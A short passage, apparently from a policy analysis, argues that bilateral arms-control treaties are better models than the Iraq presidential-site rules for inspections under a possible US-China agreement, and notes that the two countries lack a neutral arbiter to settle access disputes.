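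If the two did reach an agreement, bilateral treaties would be better models than the presidential-site rules. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, came from bilateral treaties. Such treaties also give each side leverage over the other, since a government that shuts out inspectors can expect to lose its own access to the other's sites.

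The United States and China have no equivalent of Annan, whose support for the inspectors ended the helicopter dispute. If China turned an American team away from a cluster, the team could not appeal to anyone China had to obey. The United States could shut out Chinese inspectors in return, but then each country would know less about the other.
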